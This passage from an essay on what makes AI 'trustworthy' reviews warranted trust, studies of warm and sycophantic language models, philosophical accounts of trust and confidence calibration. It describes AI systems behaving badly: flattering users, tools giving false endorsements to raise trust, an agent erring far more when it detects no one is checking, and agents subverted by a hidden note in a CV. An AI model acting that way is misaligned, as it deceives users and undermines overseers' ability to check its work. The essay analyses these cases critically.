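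A police force could use a lawful system that its officers trust exactly as much as they should, while residents of the streets where it sends them have good reason to object. Adding a condition about acceptable harm lets the definition account for this objection. But the officers and the residents may disagree about what harm is acceptable, and knowing how much the officers should trust the software won't settle that disagreement.

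## Can users trust a system to the right degree for the wrong reasons?

Suppose the X-ray tool is right on 95% of the hospital's images, and the doctor believes that it is. She got the figure from a brochure for a different product, which she thought described this tool. Her trust is at the right level, but only by luck. If a faulty update cut the tool's accuracy to 70%, she would still believe it was 95%, because the brochure would not have changed.

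The appropriate-trust definition excludes this case because it requires the tool's own behaviour to generate the trust. But it doesn't exclude a tool that brings her trust to the right level through false information. Suppose she starts with too little trust, at 80%, and the tool displays a message falsely claiming that the country's leading radiologists endorse it. The message raises her trust to 95%, the right level. The tool's behaviour has now generated appropriate trust, so the definition counts the tool as trustworthy even though the message was false.

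A system can also manipulate people without saying anything false. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even if every disclosed fact is true. The tool could have shown the doctor five genuine compliments from other hospitals and left out the complaints.

The lie may have done no harm so far, as a defender might argue, because the doctor now uses a good tool as much as she should and her patients get better diagnoses. But the same message would have raised her trust in a tool that was right only 70% of the time, so it doesn't protect her against a bad tool, or against an update that makes a good one worse.

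### Trust with a cause

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) give the best-known account of what is missing. On their account, people always trust a system to keep a particular contract, which is an explicit or unspoken agreement about what it will do. The X-ray tool's contract might be to detect pneumonia correctly, or to work equally well for patients of all races. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A user trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

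Even a contract as simple as "be correct" needs careful definition. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it is right on 80% of men's scans and 20% of women's, with equal numbers of each. A user who knows this can follow its answers for men, reverse them for women, and be right 80% of the time. The model's accuracy is still 50%, but the user has a good reason to trust some of its answers. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that the patterns separating its right answers from its wrong ones are available to the user.

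They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. More precisely, trust is warranted only if changing the system's ability to keep the contract could, at least in theory, change the user's trust. Distrust is also warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it.

Their main example is an attractive interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so the two often go together. But if a doctor trusts a tool because of its interface, her trust is unwarranted, because it wouldn't change if the model got worse. The tool may still never let her down, since the model may be good.

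The interface is still evidence of a model's quality if good interfaces and good models go together. A hospital that buys the better-looking of two tools will then choose the better model more often than not. But this only works until makers of bad models notice and spend their money on designers instead. The interface also can't show a doctor that the model has got worse since she started using it.

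Jacovi and colleagues describe two better sources of trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from seeing how a system reaches its answers and finding that its reasoning fits one's expectations of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. A patient with no idea how to read an X-ray has no such expectations, and so can't gain intrinsic trust in the X-ray tool, however simple its workings are. *Extrinsic* trust comes from outward signs, such as a good record in use, success on tests or an expert's approval, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has years of correct diagnoses behind her.

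### Making the tool worse on purpose

Asking people how much they trust a system can't reveal whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues suggest an experiment instead:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with a system that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

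How much trust changes indicates how far it was warranted. The interface example suggests also keeping the system's appearance as similar as possible. If the handicapped tool is also slower and uglier, doctors may lose trust in it for those reasons. Some differences have to remain, because users can only respond to a worse tool if they see its worse answers.

Suppose researchers cut the X-ray tool's accuracy from 95% to 75% but leave its screens, speed and tone unchanged. Three doctors report how often they think it is right (the figures are invented).

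| Doctor | Trust when the tool is right 95% of the time | Trust when it is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | 95% | 95% |
| Greg | 85% | 65% |
| Hana | 95% | 75% |

Farah's trust was at the right level before the change, but the tool's accuracy did not cause it. Greg's trust was always too low, but it was warranted because it fell by exactly as much as the tool's accuracy did. Only Hana's trust is both warranted and calibrated. Some writers use the two words as synonyms, which makes it hard to describe Farah's trust or Greg's.

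The direction of the change in trust matters as well as its size. If Farah's trust had risen to 100% as the tool got worse, it would have responded to the change, but in the wrong direction. Users also need time to notice that a tool has got worse. Suppose the researchers cut the accuracy by less, from 95% to 90%, and Hana learns the true diagnosis for only ten patients before they ask her again. There is a 35% chance that the tool got all ten right, which would give her no reason to lower her trust. Her trust would then look unwarranted, even though she would have lowered it after a few errors.

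### Warm models

People tend to trust speakers who seem confident, warm and empathetic. Mirsky and colleagues note that a language model can produce these signals whether or not it has shown that it is competent. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions, signalling that it is trustworthy, friendly and sociable. They found that models became less accurate as they became warmer.

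The researchers collected real conversations between people and AI models and rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They further trained five models on these conversations, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama. Then they asked the original and warm versions the same questions: 500 each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories.

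The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher in medicine, 4.9 points higher in trivia and 7.4 points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the question came with a remark that the user was sad, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average effect on any of the four sets.)

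Further training can damage a model in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold and terse. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. Warmth is therefore the most likely cause, though the researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported that instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may not have the same weakness.

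These experiments measured accuracy, so they need to be combined with evidence about how people respond to warmth. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of chatbots' style, cites earlier research in which warmth influenced trust in AI more than competence did. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants agreed more with the warm version when its answer was wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on how often they were right overall, and it didn't predict whether they checked the answers. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when they described the experience. The researchers think it nudged people without their noticing. That is plausible, but participants could also have noticed the warmth and not mentioned it.

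If warmth raises trust and lowers accuracy, making a chatbot warmer can make it meet the appropriate-trust definition while making it worse. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its users trust it at 70%. Its developer trains it to be warmer. Its accuracy falls by 7 points, close to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and users' trust rises by 3 points (an invented figure). Both are now at 73%, so the chatbot meets the definition it failed before. A test of warranted trust would detect the problem, because trust rose as accuracy fell.

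### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter their users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States on how this approval affected users.

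In one study, described in a 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. Everyone used GPT-4o, but the researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants then rated the model on a questionnaire that separates trust in its performance (whether it is capable and dependable, for example) from moral trust (whether it is truthful and has integrity). Those who had talked to the approving version rated it 8% higher for performance and 9% higher for morality. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, less willing to make amends and more inclined to use the model again.

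In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit, where users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Some read a reply that agreed with that judgement, and others read a flattering one that took the person's side. Those who read the flattering reply trusted the model about 6% more on both measures. If the Reddit users were right, the people who got worse advice trusted its source more, which is the reverse of warranted trust.

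The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare approval with disapproval, not with a neutral response. Part of the difference may come from people trusting a model less because it criticized them. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The live conversations also dealt with ambiguous conflicts, so nobody could establish which version gave those participants better advice.

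The experiments help to separate flattery from a friendly tone. In the experiment with imagined disputes, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Trust rose mainly because the reply told people they were right. Tone had no significant effect on trust in the model's performance, and flattery raised moral trust modestly less when the reply sounded warm. These small effects fit poorly with the research suggesting that warmth matters more than competence, although a single written reply gives people less time to start liking a chatbot than a conversation does.

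Trusting the AI less did little to protect people from its flattery. In a third experiment, 801 people read replies from the same source, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the replies. People trusted the supposed human more than the AI, but flattery swayed their judgement by a similar amount in both cases. A system could therefore lower users' trust in it to the appropriate level and still mislead them.

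### Agents that someone has tampered with

Unlike the chatbots in these experiments, which gave advice, an AI agent carries out tasks itself, such as sorting email or editing code. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone secretly turns an agent against its user. They gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent's help, in nine scenarios that included healthcare, software and hiring. In the hiring scenario, for example, a hidden note in a candidate's CV could bias the agent's recommendation. The compromised agent still looked and sounded like any other assistant.

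Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Yet 97% said they trusted AI agents, and 75.3% felt confident they could recognise the risks. Technical experts did worse than other people in some scenarios. Li and colleagues suggest that the experts focused on how the agent worked and neglected its output. Participants whom the researchers classed as having a "security mindset", a habit of healthy scepticism and independent judgement, noticed attacks more often and trusted AI slightly less (an average score of 3.68, compared with 3.96 for the others).

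The study resembles the second step of the test for warranted trust, in which researchers make a system worse without changing its appearance. Most participants' trust did not fall accordingly. Still, it would be harsh to conclude that their trust had been unwarranted all along. Someone may trust agents because agents have served them well, and would trust them less after seeing ordinary mistakes, but the attackers in these scenarios tried to leave few signs. Trust can respond to some changes in a system's merit and not to others, so it makes more sense to ask which changes a user would notice than to call trust just warranted or unwarranted.

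Li and colleagues found that security warnings, an obvious remedy, often *increased* trust because users took them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted people and made it easy to check what the agent had done.

### Good behaviour under observation

Some AI models behave differently when they classify an interaction as a test. Any definition based on behaviour therefore has to specify which behaviour counts, because users and testers mostly see how a system behaves when it is being observed.

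Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to answer patients' emails about appointments. The agent makes mistakes in 2% of replies when it detects that staff will check them, and in 20% when it detects that they won't. In the first month the manager checks every reply, finds errors in 2% and trusts the agent accordingly. Her trust is appropriate, because the agent's overall error rate is 2%.

She then decides to check only one reply in ten. The replies she checks still have a 2% error rate, so she has no reason to change her mind. But the overall error rate is now 18.2%, because 2% of the checked replies and 20% of the unchecked ones are wrong. She over-trusts the agent, though she has not changed her opinion or ignored any evidence. If trusting a system means checking it less, as Ferrario proposes, the agent deserves less trust as she trusts it more.

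This case exposes a gap in the account of warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy to a contract if it is *capable* of keeping it. The email agent is clearly capable of a 2% error rate, since it achieves one whenever staff check its work. Sociologists count trust between people as justified if it was not betrayed. Jacovi and colleagues adopt a stricter, causal definition for AI because they take AI to have well-defined capabilities and no real intentions. But the agent's capabilities don't determine what it will do, whether or not it intends anything. To close the gap, the contract would have to require a low error rate even when nobody checks.

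The causal test also gives two different results here. If researchers made the agent worse at the replies that staff check, the manager would soon trust it less. If they doubled its errors in the other replies, she wouldn't notice. Only her trust in its supervised work is warranted, but the hospital now depends mostly on its unsupervised work.

Jacovi and colleagues describe the condition that the manager's evidence fails to meet. They argue that extrinsic trust is trust in a method of evaluation, and that the method has to be sound as well as the model. The test cases must be like those the system will meet in use, and only a system that can keep the contract should be able to pass. Realistic cases won't satisfy this condition if the agent can recognise a test by some other clue. She would do better with checks that the agent can't predict, or with later evidence, such as patients who arrive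 on the wrong day.

### A repaired definition

A more demanding version of the appropriate-trust definition can deal with luck, manipulation and behaviour that depends on being watched. It counts an AI system as trustworthy if and only if the system's behaviour gives users evidence of its merit, this evidence leads them to trust it to the appropriate degree, and their trust would change if its merit changed. Merit here includes what the system does when nobody is checking.

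The last condition is not enough on its own. Suppose the X-ray tool's maker programs it to use a friendlier voice on images where it is more reliable. The doctor doesn't know this, but she trusts the tool more when she hears the friendly voice, simply because she likes it, so her trust rises and falls with the tool's reliability. If she knew what the voice meant, she could use it to judge how reliable the tool was on each image. Because she doesn't, the voice raises and lowers her trust appropriately without giving her a reason, and she couldn't object if the maker later used the same voice to sell her more scans.

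Evidence also isn't enough without the last condition. An old test report may be honest and persuasive, but a doctor who relies on it won't notice if the tool has got worse since. The condition needs limits, because no user can respond to every hidden change. A reasonable version would cover only changes large enough to affect users' decisions and give users time to discover them. How much time is a matter of judgement, and an hour might be too long for an autopilot.

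The weather app that is no more accurate than a coin toss still meets the repaired definition, because its notice is honest evidence and users would trust the app more if it improved and the notice were updated. The loan officers' scoring tool can meet the definition too, so the definition still needs a minimum level of reliability and a limit on harm to other people.

The definition may also be too strict about where the evidence comes from. Jacovi and colleagues accept an expert's opinion as a source of warranted trust for people who can't judge a system themselves. If a doctor trusts the X-ray tool because a competent regulator tested it thoroughly, and would stop if the regulator withdrew its approval, her trust seems well founded. But it doesn't help the tool meet the definition, because it is based on the regulator's work rather than the tool's behaviour. Allowing evidence from any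 source would solve this, but the definition would then set fewer requirements for how the system itself should behave.

The definition also doesn't cover whether someone should ask a machine at all. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol treat following an AI system's advice as delegation, one of several ways to handle a decision under uncertainty. People can also follow a rule, keep to a routine or proceed in small steps. Someone wondering whether to move to another city could trust a chatbot's answer to the right degree, for the right reasons, and still learn less than they would from renting a room there for a month.

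## Is appropriate reliance on a machine really trust?

Suppose the doctor believes that her X-ray tool is right 95% of the time, has good evidence for that figure and relies on the tool accordingly. Several philosophers would still deny that she trusts it, because they think nobody can trust a machine. They would say that her reliance is well judged, but that the appropriate-trust definition is wrong to count it as trust.

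These philosophers use "reliance" more broadly than automation researchers do, because they also count a willingness to depend on a machine if it rests only on a prediction of what the machine will do. Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey the debate in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Different philosophers have identified this factor as goodwill, commitment or responsibility.

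### Goodwill and betrayal

Annette Baier thought that trust differs from mere reliance because people who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill towards them. This explains her distinction between betrayal and disappointment. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* (Freiman, 2022) traces the modern distinction between trust and reliance partly to Baier and partly to Karen Jones. In 1996, before her work on rich trustworthiness, Jones argued that people who trust someone also expect that person to be moved by the thought of being counted on. She concluded that people cannot trust machinery.

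*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. If they know this, they can rely on him without trusting him. If he behaved badly, he could disappoint them but not betray them.

Ryan then asks whether anyone can trust AI. He starts with three features that the main philosophical accounts of trust share. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. The doctor's attitude to her X-ray tool can have all three. But the accounts disagree about the other party's motives, and Ryan thinks the answer to his question depends on this point.

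| Account of trust | Why the other party is expected to act | Is betrayal possible? | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | The reason doesn't matter | No | It qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Goodwill towards the person who trusts | Yes | It fails, because it feels nothing |
| Normative | It has a commitment to the person and is responsible for keeping it | Yes | It fails, because nobody can hold it responsible |

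Ryan calls the rational account a theory of reliance for two main reasons. One is that the sexist employer passes its test. The other comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who points out that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable something is, but may still disagree about whether to trust it. People also sign peace treaties with enemies who broke earlier ones, so they can trust the other side more than its record supports.

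O'Neill's point doesn't clearly separate people from machines, since two doctors who agree about a tool's accuracy may also differ in their willingness to depend on it. Ryan could reply that one of them accepts more risk, but the same might be true of two governments deciding whether to sign a treaty. The employer example is stronger because it shows that people have two different attitudes, one of which involves the other party's motives. But it doesn't show that only that attitude should be called "trust", and Lee and See's definition doesn't require goodwill.

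Ryan also worries that the word "trust" may shift blame. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, saying that the car broke someone's trust could help its manufacturer avoid responsibility. Some philosophers already argue that it would be unfair to blame developers for systems that learn and act in ways nobody controls. Ryan answers that companies have always been responsible for the safety of their products and that greater autonomy doesn't change this. His worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how people will react to a word, and he supports it with argument rather than data. People can call a bridge trustworthy without excusing its engineers, though they may be more tempted to blame a chatbot with a name and a personality instead of its developers.

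The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines, made the same objection more bluntly in 2019. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". If he is right, calling a bad X-ray tool untrustworthy is as confused as calling a good one trustworthy. A defender of the appropriate-trust definition can answer that it gives "trustworthy AI" a meaning, much as engineers gave "memory" a meaning for computers.

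As Freiman points out, Metzinger had a separate complaint, that the story of trustworthy AI is a marketing narrative invented by industry. A technical definition doesn't stop the phrase from working as marketing, since customers may read "trustworthy" on a product and assume that the company behind it means well. Metzinger also warned that good, robust AI would only help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively.

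### Counting on something that can't respond

Someone might reply that people do trust machines, just as they trust guide dogs and hospitals, which aren't individual humans either. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), the philosopher Pepijn Al tries to answer this by asking what trust is for. Al argues that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable because the trusted party can respond to being trusted. A friend who learns that you are counting on her for a lift to the airport has a new reason to turn up. Animals and institutions may be able to respond too, but narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, cannot. Telling the X-ray tool that a patient's life depends on its answer won't change how it analyses the image.

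Chatbots complicate this argument because a user can tell one that a lot depends on its answer, and the answer may change as a result. But the message is also an input like any other, so a changed answer doesn't show that the chatbot treated the user's dependence as a reason. Ryan, too, limited his argument to narrow AI, so neither argument automatically covers a general-purpose assistant that talks, remembers its users and acts for them.

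If trust in a machine is always misplaced, the appropriate level of trust is zero. Read literally, the appropriate-trust definition would then count a system as trustworthy if its behaviour led users not to trust it at all, perhaps by reminding them that it was only a program. Its supporters intend the opposite. They can avoid this result if they keep defining trust as a willingness to depend, or if they replace "trust" with "reliance" in their definition of trustworthy AI.

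The objection also points to a kind of over-trust that accuracy figures don't capture. Suppose a man uses a companion chatbot and knows exactly how often its factual answers are wrong, but also believes that it cares about him. If it has no feelings, he expects goodwill from something that has none. If the appropriate-trust definition covered only reliability, it would miss his mistake, so it should also cover what users believe about a system's motives.

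### Is it enough to communicate reliability?

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) accept that AI can't be trustworthy, because they think a trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons. But they argue that people who use AI to make decisions don't need it to be trustworthy.

Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. It combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts how likely a family is to be involved with child welfare services in the long term. An investigation is mandatory if the score is above a certain threshold. Otherwise, a staff member called a screener decides. Screeners know things that the tool doesn't take into account, for example that parents in a custody battle sometimes report each other repeatedly out of spite. These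 calls push the score up, so the screener has to judge when to disregard it.

Dorsch and Deroy ask whether a morally better tool would make this easier. If a person of perfect character replaced the tool and produced the same scores, her conscience wouldn't help the screener tell the accurate scores from the inaccurate ones. Accuracy depends on knowing what predicts abuse, and an amoral expert could know more about that than a morally perfect person.

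Dorsch and Deroy think that moral trust is useful when nobody knows how good someone is at a task. You might let your partner cut your hair even though they have never cut anyone's, because you know they care about you and will be careful. Their good character makes up for the lack of a track record. But a tool trained and tested on cases with known answers does have a track record, so Dorsch and Deroy see no need for moral trust in it.

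They would give the screener a second score for the tool's reliability. A risk score of 18 out of 20 means much more when the tool's confidence in it is 80% than when it is 20%. The tool could also explain the second score, for example by showing that its confidence would fall from 90% to 20% without a parent's recent drug charges. They cite experiments in which showing people a system's confidence helped them decide when to follow it.

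However, Dorsch and Deroy mistakenly describe the F1 score, a standard measure of how well a system classifies cases, as another name for a model's confidence. Unlike confidence, which can differ from case to case, an F1 score summarises the model's performance on a whole set of cases, so the screener can't use it to decide which risk scores to doubt.

The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) with recall (the share of real cases that the system catches):

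F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier screening example, the X-ray tool caught 95 of the 100 people with pneumonia but raised 495 false alarms. Its precision was 16% and its recall 95%, which gives an F1 score of 0.28. But it was right about 9,500 of the 10,000 people, so its accuracy was 95%. If half the people had been ill, the same tool would have had an F1 score of 0.95. A hospital that told its doctors only one of these numbers could easily mislead them.

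One of the main objections from critics of Dorsch and Deroy is about the choice of scores. Somebody has to decide which scores to report, and that decision can be biased or wrong. A score may also come from old data, or from patients unlike the ones the doctor sees. Every real task differs a little from the tests, so a good score always leaves some doubt. The problem is greater for chatbots, which people use for tasks that nobody has tested. A chatbot's result on a general benchmark is only a rough guide to whether it will give good advice about a particular tenancy dispute.

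These critics conclude that a morally sensitive machine might be useful in cases the scores don't cover, if anyone could build one. This claim is modest, since the same doubts might instead lead people to trust the engineers who choose the scores, or to rely on regulators. Users would also need evidence that the machine was morally sensitive, and a chatbot's kind words are poor evidence of that.

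Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems trained on cases with known answers, and it is persuasive for those systems. They suggest that using AI for new tasks without the right training would be bad engineering. That may be true in child welfare, but it doesn't help someone who already uses a chatbot for all sorts of tasks.

Dorsch and Deroy recommend using "trustworthy" only when it means something more than "reliable". The appropriate-trust definition does require more than reliability, because a reliable system fails it if users misjudge the system. But the extra requirement is good communication, which Dorsch and Deroy consider unrelated to morality. They call a reliable system that communicates its confidence and its reasons a "quasi-partner". They could accept nearly everything the definition requires of an X-ray tool and object only to the word "trustworthy".

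### Obligations without feelings

Some philosophers defend calling machines trustworthy by denying that the factor separating trust from mere reliance has to be psychological. They argue that a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that a machine can have obligations because it has a function. In this limited sense, a heart ought to pump blood and malfunctions if it doesn't, even though it has no motives.

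An X-ray tool can have one function based on what its designers intended and another based on what tools of its kind have done well in the past, if that success explains why hospitals still use them. Suppose the designers of a cancer-detection tool deliberately made it ignore the simplest tumours. It would work as they intended but fail to do what such tools are for. On this account, the function based on past success takes priority, so the tool is untrustworthy.

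The account also explains why different systems need different features. A credit-scoring system may need to give applicants an explanation so that they know how to improve their chances of getting a loan. A diagnostic tool may need to give patients less explanation if it would be too technical for them to understand.

A system's function can be bad for its users, which is a problem for this account. A video site's recommendation system may stay in use because it keeps people watching, which brings in advertising money. If it does this very well by recommending conspiracy theories, it meets its obligations and seems to count as trustworthy. One could avoid this by counting only the function of representing the world accurately. Cancer-detection tools would still qualify, but a program that writes useful code would not, because its job is to solve practical problems. Too many good systems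 would then count as untrustworthy.

A supporter could count only functions that benefit users. This would exclude the recommendation system if its viewers end up worse off, but someone would have to decide what benefits them, and the viewers might disagree. The account also leaves out people who never use the system, unless the system's function includes treating them fairly.

Even so, the account gives the hospital manager a standard of merit that doesn't mention trust, which the circular version of the appropriate-trust definition lacked. She could find out what X-ray tools are for and how well this one does that job, then ask how much the doctors should depend on it. But the tool would be trustworthy before any doctor had formed an opinion of it. Its effect on their trust would matter only if guiding them was part of its function, as it plausibly is for a tool that advises people rather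 than acting alone.

### Should AI have its own concept of trust?

Others think philosophers should start by asking what the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful for, rather than by analysing trust between people and then testing whether machines fit. They argue that the phrase draws attention to ethical choices that accuracy figures can hide. For example, a skin-cancer detector may have excellent results overall but do much worse on dark skin. It may also be so opaque that nobody can reconstruct how it reached a wrong diagnosis, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

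They therefore propose one concept of trust for people and another for AI. Both concepts require reliability and something ethical, and both give some reassurance to people who face a risk. The ethical part might be goodwill or a sense of duty in a person, while for an AI system it includes fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy. Since nobody claims that the system has feelings, the charge of conceptual nonsense no longer applies.

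The phrase "reliable, fair and transparent AI" could provide the same benefit without suggesting goodwill. The case for a second concept of trust depends on whether what the two concepts have in common is important enough to justify using one word for both. The proposal helps the appropriate-trust definition by letting people speak of trusting AI without confusion and by making fairness count toward the trust a system merits. It is incomplete because it doesn't make a system's trustworthiness depend on how much its users trust it.

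Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, describe a dilemma for all these accounts. If trustworthiness requires full moral agency, no machine is trustworthy. If it doesn't, trustworthiness risks becoming mere reliability, and then a good hammer is trustworthy. They respond, in a 2024 summary of a longer argument, by comparing AI with an institution. They define an AI system broadly, as a complex system embedded in the organisation that uses it. They consider it trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both.

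They apply this only to decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, which clearly include those made with the bank's loan-scoring tool. The tool's errors in the south of the city were all refusals of people who would have repaid, and a bank that responded to the morally important facts would treat this as a reason to change the tool or overrule it. If the bank did nothing, the tool would fail the second condition even though the loan officers trusted it exactly as much as its accuracy warranted. The account doesn't cover the coin-like weather app, because a forecast doesn't decide who qualifies for anything.

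This is the closest of the rival accounts to the appropriate-trust definition, because it makes communication part of trustworthiness. But, like the evidence-based definition, it doesn't require users to have seen the evidence. Its second condition also protects the refused applicants, whom the appropriate-trust definition protects only if someone adds a limit on harm to others.

### The system or its maker?

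If trust needs a trustee with motives, trust in a system may really be trust in the people and organisations behind it. Durán and Pozzi call this the reductive account. On this account, a person who trusts a bridge not to collapse really trusts its builders and maintainers. Ryan takes a similar view of the auction site eBay. Its customers rely on the website and its algorithms, but they trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud.

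Durán and Pozzi also describe an intermediate view, which they attribute to Philip Nickel. On this view, people trust an AI system when they give it discretion. If a hospital lets the X-ray tool decide which scans a radiologist should read first, the doctors expect the tool to put urgent cases at the top, but its designers are responsible for meeting that expectation.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that users of AI assistants trust both the assistant and its developer. They agree that an assistant can't truly betray anyone, but think the concept of trust still applies because people's dealings with complex, opaque and partly autonomous systems are so uncertain. This argument is weak on its own. An old lift may be unpredictable too, but that makes it less reliable, not something people can trust. Their better argument is based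 on evidence that people form bonds with such systems even when they know they are talking to a machine. If a company can exploit those bonds, they are worth studying, whatever we call them.

Manzini and colleagues distinguish each trustee's competence from its alignment, which here means fitting the user's values and interests. In their example, a user may think of a holiday-booking assistant as a friend who knows what she likes, when in fact its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access.

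| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | It can find and book a suitable flight. | It chooses flights according to the user's preferences. |
| **Developer** | It can build and test an assistant that books correctly. | It wants the assistant to serve the user, and has the skill to achieve this. |

Suppose the assistant makes 100 bookings for her without an error, but 30 of them cost £40 more than an equally good alternative because an airline paid to appear first. She trusts the assistant's competence to the right degree but over-trusts its alignment, and loses £1,200 as a result. A single measure of her trust in the assistant would hide this difference. If she finds out, she can reasonably feel betrayed by the company, though not by the software.

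The appropriate-trust definition can handle this case if "appropriate" covers alignment as well as competence. The assistant could label paid results, and its own behaviour would then correct her mistake. But its behaviour can't show her everything that matters. Manzini and colleagues think users need evidence from three places: the design of the assistant, the developer's practices, and rules or checks from outside bodies. Much of the second and third kinds comes from outside the assistant's behaviour, so the definition as worded doesn't count trust that rests on it. (Manzini and colleagues all worked at Google, which makes AI assistants, but their proposal would put more demands on such companies.)

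They also make the developer's competence and motives a condition of the assistant's trustworthiness. This is sensible for an assistant that its developer updates every few weeks, because next month's version depends on those motives. The condition is less convincing for a finished tool that runs on a hospital's own computers. Potter's employer might have founded the company that made the tool, and built it well only because he feared the regulator. The hospital would have no reason to trust him, but its doctors could still depend on the tool as much as its record justified.

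Suppose he now sells the company to an advertising firm, which leaves the tool unchanged. The doctors have no new reason to doubt the tool's current answers, but they do have a reason to doubt the next update. The appropriate-trust definition could accommodate this by treating the doctors' reliance on the tool separately from their trust in the company that controls it. The tool's behaviour can do a lot to make their reliance appropriate. For their trust in the company to be appropriate, they would also have to learn who had bought it, and an X-ray tool is unlikely to include that information.

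## How can a system be built so that users trust it appropriately?

Designers can help users judge individual answers, though they can't control everything that affects users' trust. Suppose the X-ray tool has only a 60% chance of being right about one image from the portable scanner. For the doctor to treat its answer with suitable caution, the tool has to estimate that chance accurately and display the estimate, and the doctor has to understand it and have time to act on it. Engineers have made good progress on the estimates, but experiments with users suggest that much of the benefit is lost in the later steps.

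### Estimating the chance of being right

Model calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence for each of 100 answers, about 80 are right. Engineers can measure this without involving users. To calculate expected calibration error, a common measure, they group answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

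Language models already calculate a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that they might produce next. Engineers can use these probabilities to measure a model's confidence, but the probabilities are often too high. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped solve a puzzle and was right about only 53% of the 554 pieces it placed, but its raw probabilities implied a higher accuracy.

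The researchers narrowed the gap with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The best constant in this case was 16.5. If two options have raw scores of 10 and 0, the usual conversion gives the first a probability above 99.9%, but dividing both scores by 16.5 brings it down to about 65%. The division doesn't change which option scores highest, so the model's answers stay the same. The method lowers the model's confidence in every answer, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

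### Rewarding honest confidence

Engineers can also train a model to state better estimates. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reward encourages overconfident guessing.

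Their alternative has the model state a confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, with each answer. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared part is the Brier score from the earlier 100-question example, here applied to the model's confidence instead of the user's.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
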